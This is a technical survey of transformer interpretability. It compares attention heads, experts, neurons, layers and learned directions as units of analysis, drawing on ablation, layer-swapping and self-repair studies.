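In Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, the units are neurons, which the researchers compare across all experts in a layer. They score a neuron's importance for a set of texts by the total size of its contributions to the stream:

I = ‖w‖ · √(Σ (g·a)²),

where the sum runs over all tokens, a is the neuron's activation, g is the routing weight of its expert, and w is the direction that the neuron writes. On tokens where the expert doesn't run, g is 0.

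They computed these scores in six models for nine kinds of text, covering chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. They used two separate sets of 64 documents for each kind and, for each set, selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two sets of the same kind shared 58–74% of the selected neurons, depending on the model, while sets of different kinds shared only 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

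Routing could produce this pattern by itself if medical text went to different experts than code. To test this, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the domains would overlap if each expert's neurons were ranked in the same order for every domain, so that domains differed only in how many neurons they used from each expert. If medicine used 30 neurons from an expert and code used 20, for example, all 20 would be among the 30. The predicted overlap between domains was 29–49%. The actual overlap was about 60% of the predicted overlap in five of the models and about 30% of it in the sixth, so different domains rely on partly different neurons even inside the experts they share.

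Differences in vocabulary don't explain most of the pattern either. Counting only the 6 to 11 token types that occur in all the texts left 74–91% of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap. The same token therefore engages different neurons in different contexts.

This account also explains why single experts look partly specialised. Zhou and colleagues located the neurons that were important for exactly one domain. For each domain, 13–23% of experts had significantly more than their share of these neurons, and together they held 66–83% of them. On new documents, these experts also received a larger share of the domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. An analyst would therefore find some experts that receive a larger share of medical tokens but also contain neurons that serve code or chat.

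Some of this agreement between neurons and routing comes from the scoring method, because a neuron scores higher if its expert receives more tokens. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens, the difference in routing shrank to 2–15 percentage points but remained positive in every model.

The word "domain" is the weakest part of this argument, because both sets of documents for a domain come from the same few datasets and so share a style and format as well as a subject. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice and free-form texts on the same subject shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, compared with 61–67% for two sets with the same subject and format. Some "medical" neurons might therefore respond to the form of a medical exam question. Taking the second set from datasets that didn't contribute to the first would be a better test.

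A large contribution to the stream also doesn't show what a neuron does. Removing the top 10% of neurons for chat text reduced Qwen3's score on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, from 70% to about 50%, or chance. Removing the same number of neurons with low importance across all domains did no harm. The model therefore needs the top chat neurons, but many of them may matter just as much for other kinds of text.

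Pruning gives mixed evidence on whether neurons or experts are the better unit. With three quarters of the neurons kept in GLM-4.7-Flash, the better of Zhou and colleagues' two neuron-based methods averaged 71.9 on 11 tasks, compared with 69.0 for REAP, which removes whole experts. With half kept in Qwen3, the better neuron-based method averaged 52.7, compared with 60.8 for REAP. The methods used different texts to decide what to remove, so the results don't depend only on the choice of unit.

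### What each study counts as one function

Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. both studied OLMoE using passages from versions of the same text collection, the Pile, so differences in model or text can't explain most of their disagreement. They differ mainly in what they measured, as do the other two studies.

| Study | Tokens examined | What counts as belonging together |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Those where the expert's output is largest | Passages that fit one sentence about an operation |
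| Lasy and colleagues | All tokens that the router sends to the expert | Features with similar descriptions |
| Ye and colleagues | Those with the same top expert in nine layers | Tokens with a similar meaning or role |
| Zhou and colleagues | All tokens, with large contributions counting more | Texts from the same datasets |

Whether a single expert appears to have one coherent function can depend on how we group its tokens and which ones we examine. Suppose an expert closes brackets in LaTeX, C code and citations. It has one function if we group tokens by operation, but several if we group them by topic. Suppose another expert produces large outputs on patent text and small ones on recipes and sports results. The 20 passages with the largest outputs would all be about patents, so a label based on them would seem accurate. Testing the label on all the tokens the expert receives would show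 that it doesn't fit most of them.

In Lasy and colleagues' test, labels based on an expert's strongest outputs scored low, which suggests that many real experts resemble the second example. Herbst and colleagues claim only that experts are close enough to monosemantic for a short description to be useful. Their labels are best read as descriptions of what an expert does when it contributes most.

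Whether this is enough depends on how much the weaker contributions matter, since a token can reach an expert without the expert doing anything important to it. One could test this by removing an expert's output only on tokens that don't fit its label. If the model's predictions barely changed, the unrelated features would reflect routing but have little effect on the computation. If the predictions became much worse, the expert would have several functions, and its label would describe only one of them.

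## How far order and depth make each layer a separate unit

Reordering the heads or experts within a sublayer does not change the model's output, but reordering the layers usually does, because each layer works on a stream that earlier layers have altered. A layer's position therefore sets it apart from other layers, though position matters much more for some layers than for others.

### Which layers can read which

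All layers add to the same residual stream, so each layer can read the output of every earlier layer but of no later one. The heads in one attention sublayer all read the stream before any of them writes to it, so they can't read each other's output. An induction head therefore has to be in a later layer than the previous-token head that supplies its keys.

Moving a head, neuron or expert from layer 3 to layer 7 would change the vector it reads, so the move is not a symmetry.

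The sequence allows a connection between two layers but doesn't create one. To see whether layer 7 can pick up what layer 3 writes, an analyst can multiply the matrix with which layer 3 writes by the matrix with which layer 7 reads. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. If layer 3 writes only along (1, 0) and layer 7 reads only along (0, 1), the product is zero and layer 3 has no direct effect on layer 7. (It could still have an indirect effect through a layer in between, or through the rescaling in the normalisation step.)

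A layer's output stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove such output. For example, some neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, which would erase whatever activated them.

### One space for every layer

In a feed-forward network without a residual stream, each hidden layer has its own coordinates. One can reorder the units of hidden layer 3 and adjust the matrices on either side without changing the rest of the network, as *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes.

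A transformer doesn't allow a different rotation of the residual stream at each layer. Suppose we rotate the stream by R before a layer and want it rotated by S afterwards. We can change the layer's output matrix so that its update is rotated by S. But the old stream vector x is added to that update unchanged, so it arrives as Rx when we need Sx. The two rotations must therefore be equal, and repeating the argument at each layer leaves one rotation for the whole model. The same restriction applies to reordering the stream's coordinates. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) points out that this would require adjusting the normalisation parameters and every matrix that reads those coordinates.

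Layers run in sequence but share one vector space, so an analyst can compare a direction at layer 5 with one at layer 20 without first aligning them. However, the same direction may not have the same meaning at both depths.

The layers also have to share the limited dimensions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues count 100 times as many neurons before layer 25 of a 50-layer model as there are dimensions to carry their output, so the layers can't all write to separate directions.

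### Where one layer ends

In most transformers, attention and feed-forward sublayers alternate. Nothing in the equations marks the feed-forward sublayer as the end of a layer. One could just as well group each feed-forward sublayer with the attention sublayer that follows it, leaving the first attention sublayer and the last feed-forward sublayer unpaired.

The symmetry test doesn't show that a layer is a separate unit. The known symmetries keep every sublayer in its place, so they preserve any group of sublayers, even an arbitrary one such as the attention sublayer of layer 1 and the feed-forward sublayer of layer 7. The test identifies individual sublayers as units, but pairing them into layers is a convention.

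Some models run both sublayers of a layer in parallel, computing x + A(x) + F(x), where A is attention and F is the feed-forward sublayer. The equations then define the layer's boundary, because both sublayers read the same vector and neither reads the other's output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, note that the Pythia models use this design. In Pythia, the first feed-forward sublayer has information from only the current token, because no attention output has reached the stream yet. In GPT-2, which runs the sublayers in sequence, it also has information from earlier tokens. "Layer 1" therefore refers to different amounts of computation in the two families, which matters when comparing the effects of deleting it.

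### What an exchange of two layers changes

Suppose a stream has a single coordinate h, and two layers add the updates F₁(h) = 0.1h and F₂(h) = 0.2 to it. If the first layer acts first, h becomes 1.1h and then 1.1h + 0.2. If the order is reversed, h becomes h + 0.2 and then 1.1(h + 0.2) = 1.1h + 0.22. The results differ by 0.02 because F₁ also acts on the 0.2 that F₂ added in the reversed order.

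Other interventions on the same two layers do more damage:

| Intervention | Output | Output for h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1h + 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Exchange the layers | 1.1h + 0.22 | 1.32 |
| Delete the first layer | h + 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Delete the second layer | 1.1h | 1.10 |
| Put a copy of the second layer in place of the first | h + 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Put a copy of the first layer in place of the second | 1.21h | 1.21 |

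An exchange keeps both updates and alters only their effect on each other. For any two neighbouring layers, the original order minus the exchanged order is

[F₂(h + F₁(h)) − F₂(h)] − [F₁(h + F₂(h)) − F₁(h)].

The first bracket is the change that the first layer's update causes in the second layer's update, and the second bracket is the change that the second layer's update causes in the first's. If we halve both updates in the example, the error from deleting a layer halves, but the error from swapping the two layers falls to a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.005. When updates are small, swapping two layers therefore changes the result much less than deleting one.

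Two layers can depend on each other even when swapping them leaves the output unchanged, because each may change the other's contribution by the same amount. Suppose each layer adds its output to its input, with F₁(h) = 0.1h and F₂(h) = 0.2h. Both orders give 1.32h, yet the second layer adds 0.22h after the first and would add only 0.2h without it. Swapping two identical layers never changes the output, however strongly one depends on the other.

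### Deleting and reordering layers in trained models

Early experiments on image networks suggested that residual connections make layers less dependent on their exact neighbours. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), networks with such connections survive the deletion of a layer, but convolutional networks without them do not. The paper also reports the same experiment on transformers, where only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

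Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, as the example above would suggest for small updates. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in the Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

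Lad and colleagues used these and other measurements to propose that a model works in four stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, which fits the finding that their heads attend more to the last five tokens than later heads do. The next layers build up features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction. From about halfway, many components jointly push the stream towards likely next tokens, and the last layers remove information that would interfere with the final prediction. They stress that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once. If the proposal is right, depth separates broad regions of the network more clearly than it separates adjacent layers.

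In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered the middle layers of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They skipped a series of consecutive middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs. They also replaced each of these layers with a copy of the centre one. Performance declined gradually under most of these changes. The models did better with the layers in reverse or random order than with the layers skipped, so the layers still contributed something useful when their input came from the wrong layer.

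Replacing the layers with copies of the centre one did by far the most damage. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions, and copying would do no harm if they all computed the same thing. But skipping the layers also removes those different functions, and it did less damage, so much of the harm must come from the extra copies, which repeat an update that the model needs only once, as with the 0.40 in the table.

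Layer order mattered more for some tasks than for others. Scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell fastest under most of the changes. Running the layers in parallel lowered them sharply, while scores on other tasks declined gradually. Choosing a plausible ending for an everyday story depended less on order. An analyst who tests layers only on easy text could therefore underestimate how much their order matters.

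The choice of measure also matters. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (Tao, Cheng and Xie, 2026) measures how often bypassing one layer changes the most likely next token. By the end of training, the average over the middle layers of OLMo-2 7B was 13% on general text, a noticeable effect.

Tao and colleagues tracked this measure during the training of five open models. Layers that mattered more than others tended to remain more important as training continued. Across 11 combinations of model and type of text, the median rank correlation was 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last. But the sizes of the effects changed a lot, and about a fifth of the layers accounted for a median of 66% of the total change.

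Bypassing a layer can have a larger effect later in training because the layer's update has grown, even if later layers don't rely on it more. In six training runs of Pythia-160M, bypassing a layer changed the top prediction on 29% of tokens early in training and on 37% at the end. Over the same period, the missing update grew from 0.39 to 0.59 of the length of the stream vector. When Tao and colleagues rescaled the updates to the same relative size at both checkpoints, the effect on the output, measured by how much two distributions differ, fell slightly from 0.0290 to 0.0264. The rest of the network had therefore become slightly less sensitive to losing an update of a given relative size. The balance between update size and sensitivity was different in OLMo-2 7B, so this isn't a general rule.

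### How much later layers build on earlier ones

Deleting a layer shows how much the output depends on it, but not whether the layer affects the output directly or by changing what later layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these effects in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time on ten GSM8K problems and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed.

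Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the updates made by later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The effect on the prediction was about the same in both cases. Layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another, more like heads in one sublayer than like steps in a chain.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only for tokens up to some position in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a layer can affect other positions only through the attention sublayers above it, and a late layer has few of these. The residual stream also grows in magnitude with depth, and normalisation divides it by that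 magnitude, so an update of a given size changes the input of later layers less. But neither effect alone would produce the sharp change they found around the middle.

At that depth, the layers' updates also became smaller relative to the stream and switched from mostly pointing against the existing stream vector to mostly pointing along it. The model's provisional prediction began to approach the final one at the same point. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token.

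Some pairs of layers depend strongly on each other. In a further test, the researchers removed one layer's update from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread any further. This had little effect for most pairs but a large effect for a few, and the layers in those pairs were not always close together. One would expect this pattern from mechanisms such as induction heads.

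If a model solved problems one step per layer, harder problems should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on questions that require several facts in a row and on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The depth at which layers had their influence stayed about the same as difficulty increased. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that arithmetic depends on layer order, since a fixed sequence of steps can be essential for both easy and hard problems.

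They then asked what a deeper model does with its additional layers. For every pair of layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller one's. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. They infer that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers. However, because they measured total prediction error, they could have missed a new computation that takes up a small part of the stream. The result is still a reason not to expect layer 20 to have the same role in two models of different depth.

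### Why exchange and replacement disagree

Researchers often call two layers redundant if some change involving both has little effect on the model's predictions. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows that whether two layers seem redundant depends on which change is made. In a replacement, a copy of layer j takes the place of layer i, so j runs twice and i doesn't run. In an interchange, the two layers trade places and each still runs once. For both changes, Garcia measures the distance between the layers as the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's. For replacement, Garcia tries both directions and keeps the larger divergence.

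In Qwen3-8B, the closest pair had a distance of 0.171 under replacement and 0.056 under interchange. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.005 and 0.001. Many neighbouring layers in Llama can therefore replace one another almost perfectly. None of the pairs tested in Qwen came close to this, although some could be interchanged with little effect.

Garcia then used each distance to choose layers to delete and measured the increase in perplexity:

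| Model and layers deleted | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3 of 36 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, 5 of 36 | 45.4% | 116.5% | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 of 32 | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 32 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 142.1% |

The choice of protocol clearly matters in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama. But the figures support interchange as a guide less strongly than they appear to. The Qwen figures come from a version that picked layers only from a cluster between layers 15 and 21. When the chosen layers were spread out, the increases were 15.3% and 55.1%, and the first is close to the result for the random set. With three layers deleted from Llama, neither method did much better than random choice.

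Garcia also reports how well each distance predicts the damage from deleting a single layer. In Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for interchange. Replacement predicted this damage better overall, even though the layers it ranked first for removal were bad choices.

Two layers can trade places even when the update each adds depends on whether the other has run, as the example with 0.1h and 0.2h shows. Part of Garcia's case for interchange is that the updates must be nearly the same either way, but Garcia rightly presents this argument as a heuristic and relies on the experiments.

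Replacement distance exceeds interchange distance by a margin that grows during training. Averaged over neighbouring layers, this margin was about 0.03 in untrained Pythia models. By the end of training, it was 0.26 in the model with 410 million parameters and 0.40 in the one with 1.4 billion. Layers have a fixed order from the start, but they become hard to substitute for one another only as they learn different things.

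Layers that can replace each other need not have similar weights. In GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 and 5 were the pair that could best replace each other, and deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by only 5.1%, but merging the two by averaging their weights raised it by 677%. This is probably because the order of heads and neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 12 of layer 4 need not resemble neuron 12 of layer 5, and averaging blends unrelated parts.

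### Features that span layers

Even when layers do different things, the features they use may not belong to any single layer. Jermyn and colleagues tested this for attention in an 18-layer model. They chose layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads, and trained separate sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors from layer 4, from layer 10, and from both layers together.

At the same reconstruction error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. Jermyn and colleagues consider this preliminary result significant evidence that attention representations cross layers.

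We would also expect the joint autoencoder to need half as many active features if both layers read the same features from the stream. If 50 features are active at a token in layer 4 and the same 50 are still there in layer 10, the separate autoencoders need 100 active features between them, and the joint one needs 50. So the result shows that the two layers handle much of the same information, but not that they carry out one computation together. An earlier layer could have written the features, and layers 4 and 10 could read them for different purposes.

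A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers, giving each feature one activation but a separate output direction for every layer. If a feature for "inside quotation marks" enters the residual stream at layer 3 and stays until layer 20, autoencoders trained on single layers would find 18 copies of it, and an analyst would have to work out that they belong together. A crosscoder can represent all of them as one feature, even if its direction changes from layer to layer.

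Cross-layer transcoders try to model the computation itself. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of that layer's feed-forward sublayer and of all later ones. If layer 5 detects a property and layers 6 to 9 each strengthen the signal, one feature can account for the whole series. This explanation is shorter, but it leaves out how the strengthening in layer 7 depends on that layer's weights and input, because the transcoder computes it directly from the activation at layer 5. An analyst who wants to predict the effect of removing layer 7 still has to examine the model's individual layers.

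Researchers use such features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. Jermyn and colleagues note that with cross-layer transcoders alone, each connection in the graph adds up all routes through the attention heads of every layer. When they added features for attention outputs, the graph also showed the layer and position of an attention step. They found this moderately useful, but less than they had hoped, because one could often guess the new features from the old graph. A version whose attention features could also span layers reconstructed the model better and simplified the graphs somewhat.

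The best unit for describing what the network represents may therefore span several layers, for both feed-forward features and attention, as the paths through experts did for routing, but the layers are still where one can intervene.

### Several residual streams

Some recent models replace the single stream with several parallel ones. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, write out how a sublayer F works in this design:

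1. It reads a weighted sum of the streams, u = Σₛ pₛxₛ, where xₛ is the vector in stream s.
2. It computes a single update, v = F(u).
3. A matrix A mixes the old streams, and each stream receives its own share of the update, so the new xₛ is Σₜ Aₛₜxₜ + qₛv.

The model recomputes the weights p and q and the matrix A for each token. *mHC* (2025), which introduced this version, requires the entries of A to be nonnegative and every row and column to add up to 1. If two streams hold the values 4 and 0 and A has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), mixing turns them into 3 and 1, which still add up to 4. Because the columns add up to 1, mixing never changes the sum of the streams, so this sum accumulates updates just as an ordinary residual stream does.

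The layers still run in sequence and share one space. Rotating all streams by the same R, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the function unchanged. Rotating each stream differently generally changes the function, because step 1 adds the streams together and no single matrix can undo the separate rotations. Relabelling the streams throughout the model leaves the function unchanged, much as reordering heads does.

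Using several streams does change how strongly one layer can read another. If layer 3 writes almost entirely to stream 1, layer 7 reads almost entirely from stream 2, and there is little mixing in between, layer 7 receives hardly anything from layer 3, even if it is sensitive to the directions in which layer 3 writes. To describe the connection, an analyst therefore needs the read, write and mixing weights for the token in question as well as the virtual weights.

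The streams might themselves be units of analysis. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) set two streams to zero at a given layer of a four-stream language model with 781 million parameters, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the predictions this repaired. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2 (numbered from 0), restoring either one repaired 75–81% of the damage on average. When they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% but restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%, although the two streams' contents looked fairly similar, so similar streams are not always interchangeable. Setting half the streams to zero also gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, and the percentages may partly reflect the effect of those unfamiliar inputs.

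Agarwal and colleagues added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a text encoder, and trained it to find relevant documents both by matching words and by matching meaning. Having separate streams wasn't enough to make them specialise in this encoder. When both objectives used all the streams, the streams stayed highly similar throughout the network. When each objective used its own streams at the output, they diverged only in the last layers. The streams started as identical copies, which favours similarity, so a model trained with several streams from the beginning could behave differently.

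### Layers that run more than once

Other designs use the same weights at several depths. Swapping two passes through such a layer changes nothing, because both use the same weights, and any change to those weights affects every pass. "Layer" can therefore mean a set of weights or a step in the computation, and an analyst has to say which. A head in a reused layer may do one thing on the first pass and another on the third, because the stream it reads has changed. Deleting the head's weights would remove both behaviours, while blocking its output on a single pass would let an analyst test one at a time.

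Csordás and colleagues compared one such model, MoEUT, with ordinary transformers of similar size, about 244 million parameters, on generated mathematics problems. They replaced the stream at one token and layer with an uninformative average, and checked how late in the network the replacement still affected the answer. In the examples they examined, MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary models, and the depth seemed to vary more with the problem. Sharing weights could help because the model can reuse at a later step what it learns to do at an early one. But the ordinary transformers in this experiment also used later layers for later steps, though less than MoEUT did, while the large pretrained models did not. The training data may therefore matter as well as the reuse of layers, and four problems are too few to tell how much each contributes.

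## When to start from heads, experts or layers

An analyst who wants to explain a model's behavior has to choose which kind of unit to start from. That choice determines how many parts there are to examine and which questions the analysis can answer.

### Counting the candidates

The simplest search is to remove one unit at a time and measure the damage. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that this takes one evaluation per head, and the same holds for any other kind of unit. Pairs matter too, because if two units do the same job, removing either one alone does little harm.

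| Unit | Candidates | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of GPT-2 small | 12 | 66 |
| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 |
| Feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 680 million |
| Layers of OLMoE | 16 | 120 |
| Experts of OLMoE | 1,024 | 523,776 |
| Experts of OLMoE that run on one token | 128 | 8,128 |

The last row is much smaller because the router picks only 8 experts per layer. The table leaves out learned directions because their number depends on the size of the dictionary, which the analyst chooses.

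Computing time is only part of the problem, since there are faster methods than removing units one by one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate every component's direct contribution to a token's final score from a single run. These contributions leave out the effects that heads have through other heads, such as those of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, but gradient methods can estimate these indirect effects in a few more runs.

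Coarse units are also few enough for a person to check them all. Someone can look through 144 attention patterns, but could hardly look through examples for 36,864 neurons. Testing fewer units also produces fewer false alarms, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant units will flag one or two heads but more than 360 neurons.

However, a coarse search can hide effects that cancel inside a unit. If one direction in a head raises the score of "Mary" by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing the head leaves the score unchanged, and the analyst will drop the head from the list. A coarse search can also combine separate functions into one measurement. A head that matters for both dates and line breaks gets a single importance score, which depends on how often each occurs in the test data.

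### Matching the unit to the question

| Question | Unit to start from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How does information get from one position to another? | Attention head | Behaviours that several heads share |
| Which feed-forward computation runs on this token? | Expert | Separate functions inside one expert |
| When does a result become available? | Layer or sublayer | Which part of the layer produced it |
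| Which concept does the model represent? | Learned direction | How the model computes and uses it |
| Which nonlinear step produces a response? | Neuron | Features spread over many neurons |

In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions, so any explanation of that movement has to involve them, even if it later divides or combines them. Layers suit questions about timing because they run in a fixed order. But there is no architectural reason for a concept to have its own head or layer, so an analyst who wants to know whether a model represents the country a city is in should look for a direction in activation space.

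An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the model depends on the information the head takes from them. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues in which heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important when removed. Heads that attended to rare words had lower average attention but proved essential.

Many questions combine several rows of the table. To explain why GPT-2 small answers "Mary", one might ask when the answer becomes available at the last token, which heads move the information there, and what that information is. This means studying layers first, then heads, then directions.

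### Testing whether a unit will serve

A good description of a unit predicts what it does on ordinary text, not only on the prompts that led to the description. The descriptions of the line-width head, many experts and the backup name movers failed this test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, note that on more general text the backup name movers also move names when nothing is missing, so "backup" describes their role in one kind of sentence. Because most heads have a large effect on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda often study the 2% of tokens where a head's effect is largest. That is a sensible way to learn what a head does at its strongest, but a description also has to hold on the other 98%.

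The effects of removing units one at a time should be consistent with the effect of removing them together. If removing one unit lowers performance by 1 point and removing another lowers it by 2, removing both should lower it by 3 if they act independently. A drop of 5 suggests that each can partly replace the other, while a drop of 2 suggests that they are steps in the same process, which fails if either is missing. Kadem and Zheng warn that units in transformers often don't act independently. In those cases, the drop from removing one unit doesn't measure its importance, and the analyst should study the units together.

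A group of units should also do better than random groups of the same size. Removing any ten heads does some damage, so damage alone is weak evidence that a particular ten belong together. An expert could be compared with a random set of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

Finally, a unit that recurs across training runs is more likely to reflect the task than an accident of one run. Previous-token heads recur reliably, but many heads in middle layers do not. An analysis of a unit that doesn't recur can still be correct for the model studied, but the analyst can't expect to find the same unit in the next model. Learned directions need to be checked for recurrence twice, once after retraining the model and once after retraining the tool that found them.

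### Self-repair

When an analyst removes a head, the rest of the network often makes up for part of the loss. This self-repair can make the results of such ablations misleading. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair for whole attention sublayers, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it might teach the network to cope with missing parts.

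Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If the direct effect is 0.5, but replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3. Across a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly between tokens, and on some of them the prediction improved when the head's output was replaced.

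Some of this repair comes from the last normalisation alone, without any response from other heads or neurons. The normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, and removing a head often makes the stream shorter. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and if the smaller divisor raises all scores by 2%, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The score therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

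The size of the effect depends on how one removes the head. Setting the output of one Pythia-160M head to zero shrank the normalisation divisor on all the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing the output with the head's output from other text shrank the divisor on 91% of those tokens. One suggestion is to avoid setting outputs to zero or to hold the normalisation fixed.

Other repair comes from neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but not always the same ones. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

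Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this erasure. On their account, later parts of the network counteract a component all the time, and self-repair happens because they stop when the component is removed, not because a dormant part switches on.

Complete removal can't distinguish these two accounts, so they varied the strength of a signal instead. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement that a statement was true or false. They set this signal to different strengths λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is none, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Then they measured the contribution E of 81 later directions to the judgement. A part that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Most directions instead followed a straight line,

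E(λ) = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants for each direction and type of statement. The erasing neuron in the example above has a = 0 and γ = −0.7.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

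This is good evidence that much self-repair is a standing response, but not that all of it is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the sample isn't representative. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates several sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. After ten heads were removed, 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair came from a net change in feed-forward sublayers and other heads, excluding heads that suppress copying. That figure doesn't settle the dispute, because the net change could come from parts that switch on or parts that stop opposing the removed heads.

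### Looking for the backups

Self-repair makes important heads look dispensable when only those heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the gap between the scores of the two names changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

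A mismatch like this shows that one can't measure the importance of these heads individually, but a head could still be the right unit of analysis.

Gong and colleagues use the mismatch to find backups. They start with a set of heads that the analyst already considers important and compare two numbers for every other head:

1. They measure how much the output changes when they remove the candidate from the intact model.
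2. They remove the important set first and measure how much the output changes when they remove the candidate as well.
3. They rank the candidates by how much the effect grows.

For GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations: two for each of 141 candidates and two for reference. Starting from three neurons would take more than 73,000.

The method ranked a known backup above another head chosen at random 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues also drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, damage from removal, and how much they changed the output. When they started from these sets instead of the name movers, the method ranked the known backup higher only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Its ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on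 how badly their removal damages the model.

They then removed the name movers while keeping the outputs of the heads they had found fixed at their normal values. The gap between the names fell sharply, so these heads carry out the repair. Freezing later parts this way is a useful check whenever single and joint ablations disagree.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair when the goal is only to decide which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

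### What benchmark comparisons found

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability methods on shared tasks and models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds the components behind a behaviour. They keep only the connections the method ranks highest, replace the others with their values on a contrasting prompt, and repeat this for circuits of many sizes. The score measures how much the reduced model's preference for the correct answer differs from the full model's, so 0 is best.

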